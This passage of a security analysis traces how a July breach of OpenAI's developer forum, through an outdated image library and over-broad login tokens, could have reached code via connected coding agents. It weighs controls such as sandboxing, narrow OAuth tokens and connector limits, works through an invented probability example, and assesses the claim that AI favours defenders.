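By 26 October, a researcher had recorded 35 successful intrusions on decoy servers that he had deliberately made easy to attack, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) found that no public exploit yet worked reliably on an ordinary PHP server. CrowdSec sells protection against such attacks, so it had little reason to play down the danger. The security firm Trail of Bits reportedly had an exploit that did work on ordinary servers, but kept it private.

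A business can lose a day's trade to a flaw even if no criminal has managed to use it. Japanese banks went offline because of these flaws, and Wikipedia took some services down until it could install the fix.

Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* (2026) describes a similar case in July. Searchlight Cyber, another security firm, had used GPT-5.6 Sol to find two WordPress flaws that together let anyone run commands on a standard site running a recent version. Tenable (2026) reports that public exploits appeared within hours of the announcement on 17 July and that real attacks followed within days. The WordPress flaws affected fewer sites than the PHP ones but caused more confirmed harm, probably because the exploits worked on a standard installation with little adjustment.

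So the number of sites that contain a flaw doesn't reliably predict how many will be hacked. But the PHP case does confirm that outdated components are common. Arghire reports that many servers run old versions, and Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists no official fix for PHP 8.1 or earlier. A company on one of those versions has to move its website to a newer version of PHP before it can install an official fix.

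### How common the other two conditions are

Nobody can scan the internet for login tokens that grant too much access. A scan can often detect which version of PHP a server runs, but only the company that issues a token and the sites that receive it can see what it permits. A company also can't report a mistake it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI apparently hadn't noticed this one.

OpenAI's exact mistake is probably unusual. Many companies buy their login system from Microsoft, Google or Okta, and a basic sign-in request to one of these covers only details such as a name and email address. OpenAI runs its own login service for its products and used it for the forum too. Other software companies are the most likely to repeat the error, because they also tend to have a product and a customer forum behind the same login.

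A broader version of the weakness is common, though. Companies often give a supplier powerful tokens on purpose, so its software can work with their data. In August 2025 thieves stole such tokens from Drift, a sales chatbot, and used them to copy records from its customers' accounts with Salesforce, which stores companies' sales data. Google's threat intelligence group said more than 700 organisations might be affected. The thieves didn't need a flaw in Salesforce, because the customers had given Drift permission to read the records.

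Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that third parties played a part in 30% of the breaches it studied, twice the previous year's share. This figure covers flaws in suppliers' software as well as stolen tokens, so it is better evidence of risk from suppliers in general than of risk from logins specifically.

Connected AI accounts are even harder to count, but there are probably many of them, because a coding agent is of little use to a company until it can read the company's code. AI companies also encourage firms to grant this access. *The Defender's Window*, a post Brockman wrote after the Hugging Face attack, advises firms to give their security teams an agent with approved access to code, infrastructure settings and technical documents. This may be good advice, but a company that follows it will meet the third condition if it didn't already.

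A company could also have been exposed in July without making any of these mistakes. OpenAI's forum is open to developers everywhere, and their accounts may have been at risk as well as those of OpenAI's employees. If a developer at a bank had asked a question on the forum and had connected Codex to the bank's repositories, an intruder might have been able to reach the bank's code. The bank would have had no control over libheif or the tokens, and its only protection would have been the limits it had set on Codex. This is the best argument for Fortune's warning to every company, although it applies only to companies whose staff used both the forum and a connector.

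### What would have broken each link

**Tracking and rebuilding dependencies.** The usual advice is to list every component, including those in the operating system, and to rebuild the software when one needs a fix. The list would have revealed the old libheif, because the flaw had been in the public catalogue since May. But rebuilding the forum on 25 July would have reinstalled the same faulty library, because Debian had no corrected package until August. Somebody would have had to compile a newer libheif from source and maintain that version themselves, which is a lot of work to support one picture format. OpenAI couldn't have rebuilt the forum anyway, because Discourse hosts it.

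**Switching off the format** was the easiest way to stop the attack at its first step. SecureLayer7 gives a single line of code that makes sharp refuse HEIF and AVIF pictures, and a forum could have done the equivalent without waiting for Debian. Members would have had to convert some iPhone photographs before posting them. The weakness is that somebody has to think beforehand of switching off a feature that seems harmless and that users like.

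**Sandboxing.** The sandbox that Discourse added would have confined the intruders to the part of the server that converts pictures, unless they had a second flaw that let them escape. Sandboxing takes engineering work and can slow uploads. A sandbox that handles one picture after another can also leak one member's picture to another, so Hacktron recommends short-lived sandboxes.

Rules inside the image program offer weaker protection than a sandbox. ImageMagick has policies that forbid risky formats, but BeyondMachines describes ways around them that an AI tool found. Under one policy, an attacker could get a forbidden file accepted by ending its name in .jpg. A sandbox can still help when the program fails to recognise a dangerous file.

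**Narrow login tokens.** These tokens use a system called OAuth. RFC 9700, the internet standards body's 2025 guidance on OAuth, recommends that each token carry only the permissions it needs and work only with the services it is meant for. A forum token that met this standard would have been useless in ChatGPT and Codex. NIST SP 800-63C, the US government's guidelines on using one account across several services, has a similar rule. The message that tells a site who has logged in must name the site it is for.

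RFC 9700 also recommends tying a token to a secret key held by the site that receives it, so that a thief can't use the token elsewhere. This would have helped less in July, because the researchers could run commands on the forum's server and could probably have used its key too.

Narrowing the tokens' permissions also took little effort, and OpenAI did it on the day it received the report. The main risk is that some feature may depend on the extra permissions without anyone knowing, and stop working. When companies fail to narrow tokens, it is mostly through neglect, because a token with too many permissions still works and no user will complain about it.

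**Fresh authentication.** OpenAI could have required an employee to confirm their identity again, with a fingerprint or a security key, before Codex touched the main repository. The researchers had tokens but couldn't have supplied the employee's fingerprint or key. Under NIST's guidelines, an access token doesn't prove that its owner is present, because it can remain valid after the owner has left. But people use coding agents largely so they can leave them to work alone. If an agent asks for confirmation twenty times a day, its owner will soon approve requests without reading them.

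**Limited connector permissions.** A company can restrict an agent to the repositories it needs, or let it read code but not change it. Brockman recommends starting with a read-only scan of a single repository. Read-only access would have prevented the pull request but not the theft of code, which is the greater danger for a company whose code is valuable. A company with a monorepo would have to split up the code first, at considerable cost, or accept the risk of giving the agent access to all of it.

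Brockman would keep **human review** for consequential changes. It would not have stopped the researchers, but it might be the last obstacle to someone planting malicious code. It takes time from people who can read code well, and it is weakest when agents produce many changes, because reviewers get tired and a malicious change can look like all the others.

The first three controls were mostly up to Discourse, and the other four to OpenAI. A company that uses hosted software is usually in OpenAI's position. It can ask a supplier about old libraries, but it has much more control over what an intruder can do after breaking into the supplier.

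### A worked example

Every figure in this example is invented. Suppose a firm has 1,000 staff and 30% of them log in to a supplier's forum with their company account. The firm has made OpenAI's mistake, so a token from the forum also gives access to the employee's AI account. One in five of these employees has connected their AI account to the firm's code.

An intruder on the forum's server could then reach 300 AI accounts, 60 of which give access to code. The intruder needs only one of those 60 to work. If each independently has a 5% chance of having a usable token on the server during the break-in, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

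The firm considers two controls, removing half of the code connectors or narrowing the tokens. In the table, "with leftovers" means that the firm narrows the tokens but forgets to cancel the old ones, which a tenth of the forum's users still have.

| Set-up | AI accounts exposed | Accounts that lead to code | Chance of reaching code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither control | 300 | 60 | 95% |
| Half the connectors removed | 300 | 30 | 79% |
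| Narrow tokens, with leftovers | 30 | 6 | 26% |
| Both controls, with leftovers | 30 | 3 | 14% |
| Narrow tokens, old ones cancelled | 0 | 0 | 0% |

If a firm removes half the connectors, the intruder still gets in about four times out of five. When many accounts lead to the same place, a firm has to remove nearly all of them before its odds improve much. Narrowing the tokens works better because it affects all the accounts at once, and cancelling the old tokens matters almost as much as changing the setting.

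The calculation depends heavily on the 5%. If an intruder stayed for weeks and collected new tokens as people logged in, the chance for each account would be far higher, and even three accounts might be enough. The accounts are also unlikely to be independent, since a setting that makes one token expire quickly would affect the others too.

Connector limits look poor in this example partly because the firm controls its own login. The bank whose developer used OpenAI's forum could not have narrowed OpenAI's tokens, so it would have had to rely on connector limits.

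### The case that AI favours defenders

Brockman argues in his post that the models that help attackers find old flaws can also help companies find and repair them first. He asked ChatGPT, running a model that anyone could buy, to check his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour, partly by moving the site to a different host. He thinks AI may eventually give defenders a lasting advantage, because models could write much safer code and prove mathematically that it is secure.

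This example shows how little effort a security check now takes, but it is weaker evidence about repairs at a company. Brockman's site is a set of static pages, and few people would have suffered if it had stopped working for an afternoon. A hospital or a bank can't let an agent move its systems to a new host in an hour, however good the agent is, because someone first has to find out what else depends on them.

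Larger projects support his claim about finding flaws. Trail of Bits worked with OpenAI on Patch the Planet, a project to repair open-source software. The firm reports in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) that it found hundreds of bugs and submitted 64 pull requests across 19 projects in the first week. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used an AI system to scan 3,915 open-source projects and found 14,090 new vulnerabilities, an average of about 3.6 per project.

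Unit 42 compares this with OSS-Fuzz, an automated testing service that had helped to find *and fix* more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in about seven years. The comparison makes the newer system look slightly better than it is, because it only drafts fixes, and a draft protects nobody until a project's maintainers accept it. Trail of Bits describes those maintainers as already overstretched. Projects in Patch the Planet could count on outside engineers to check the findings first, but most projects can't.

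OpenAI's own experience is a reason for some caution about using AI models to find these weaknesses. Brockman writes that the company continuously uses its models to look for "overly privileged identities" and "unintentional trust boundaries", meaning accounts with too much power and systems that trust each other by mistake. The forum's tokens were a clear case of both. He wrote this in August, after OpenAI had fixed the tokens, so the searches may have started or improved because of the July hack. But three outsiders found the problem before OpenAI's models did, even though OpenAI has as much access to those models as anyone could.

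The argument is weakest for companies that patch slowly. The developers of libheif had already corrected the flaw that gave access to the forum, so a better tool for finding flaws would not have helped. Debian then released its corrected package 81 days after the flaw entered the public catalogue. An attacker with AI may need only a few days to write an exploit for such a flaw.

Brockman's "window" is also short. OpenAI gave its strongest security tools to trusted defenders first, but he writes that freely available models are only a few months behind. A company that takes a few months to install a fix gets little benefit from that head start.

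Automatic updates are one way to get fixes installed sooner. WordPress forced its July fix onto affected sites, which must have protected many whose owners would otherwise have waited weeks. But an automatic update can break a site while nobody is watching, so many companies turn automatic updates off for their most important systems.

AI could help with this too. Brockman's list of ten steps includes having an agent work through a company's old security reports, write the fixes and test them. That should help a firm that patches slowly because its staff are busy. Moving a website off PHP 8.1, for example, involves a lot of dull rewriting that a coding agent could do well. An agent would help much less where the firm has to wait for a supplier, or where nobody will take responsibility if the new version fails.
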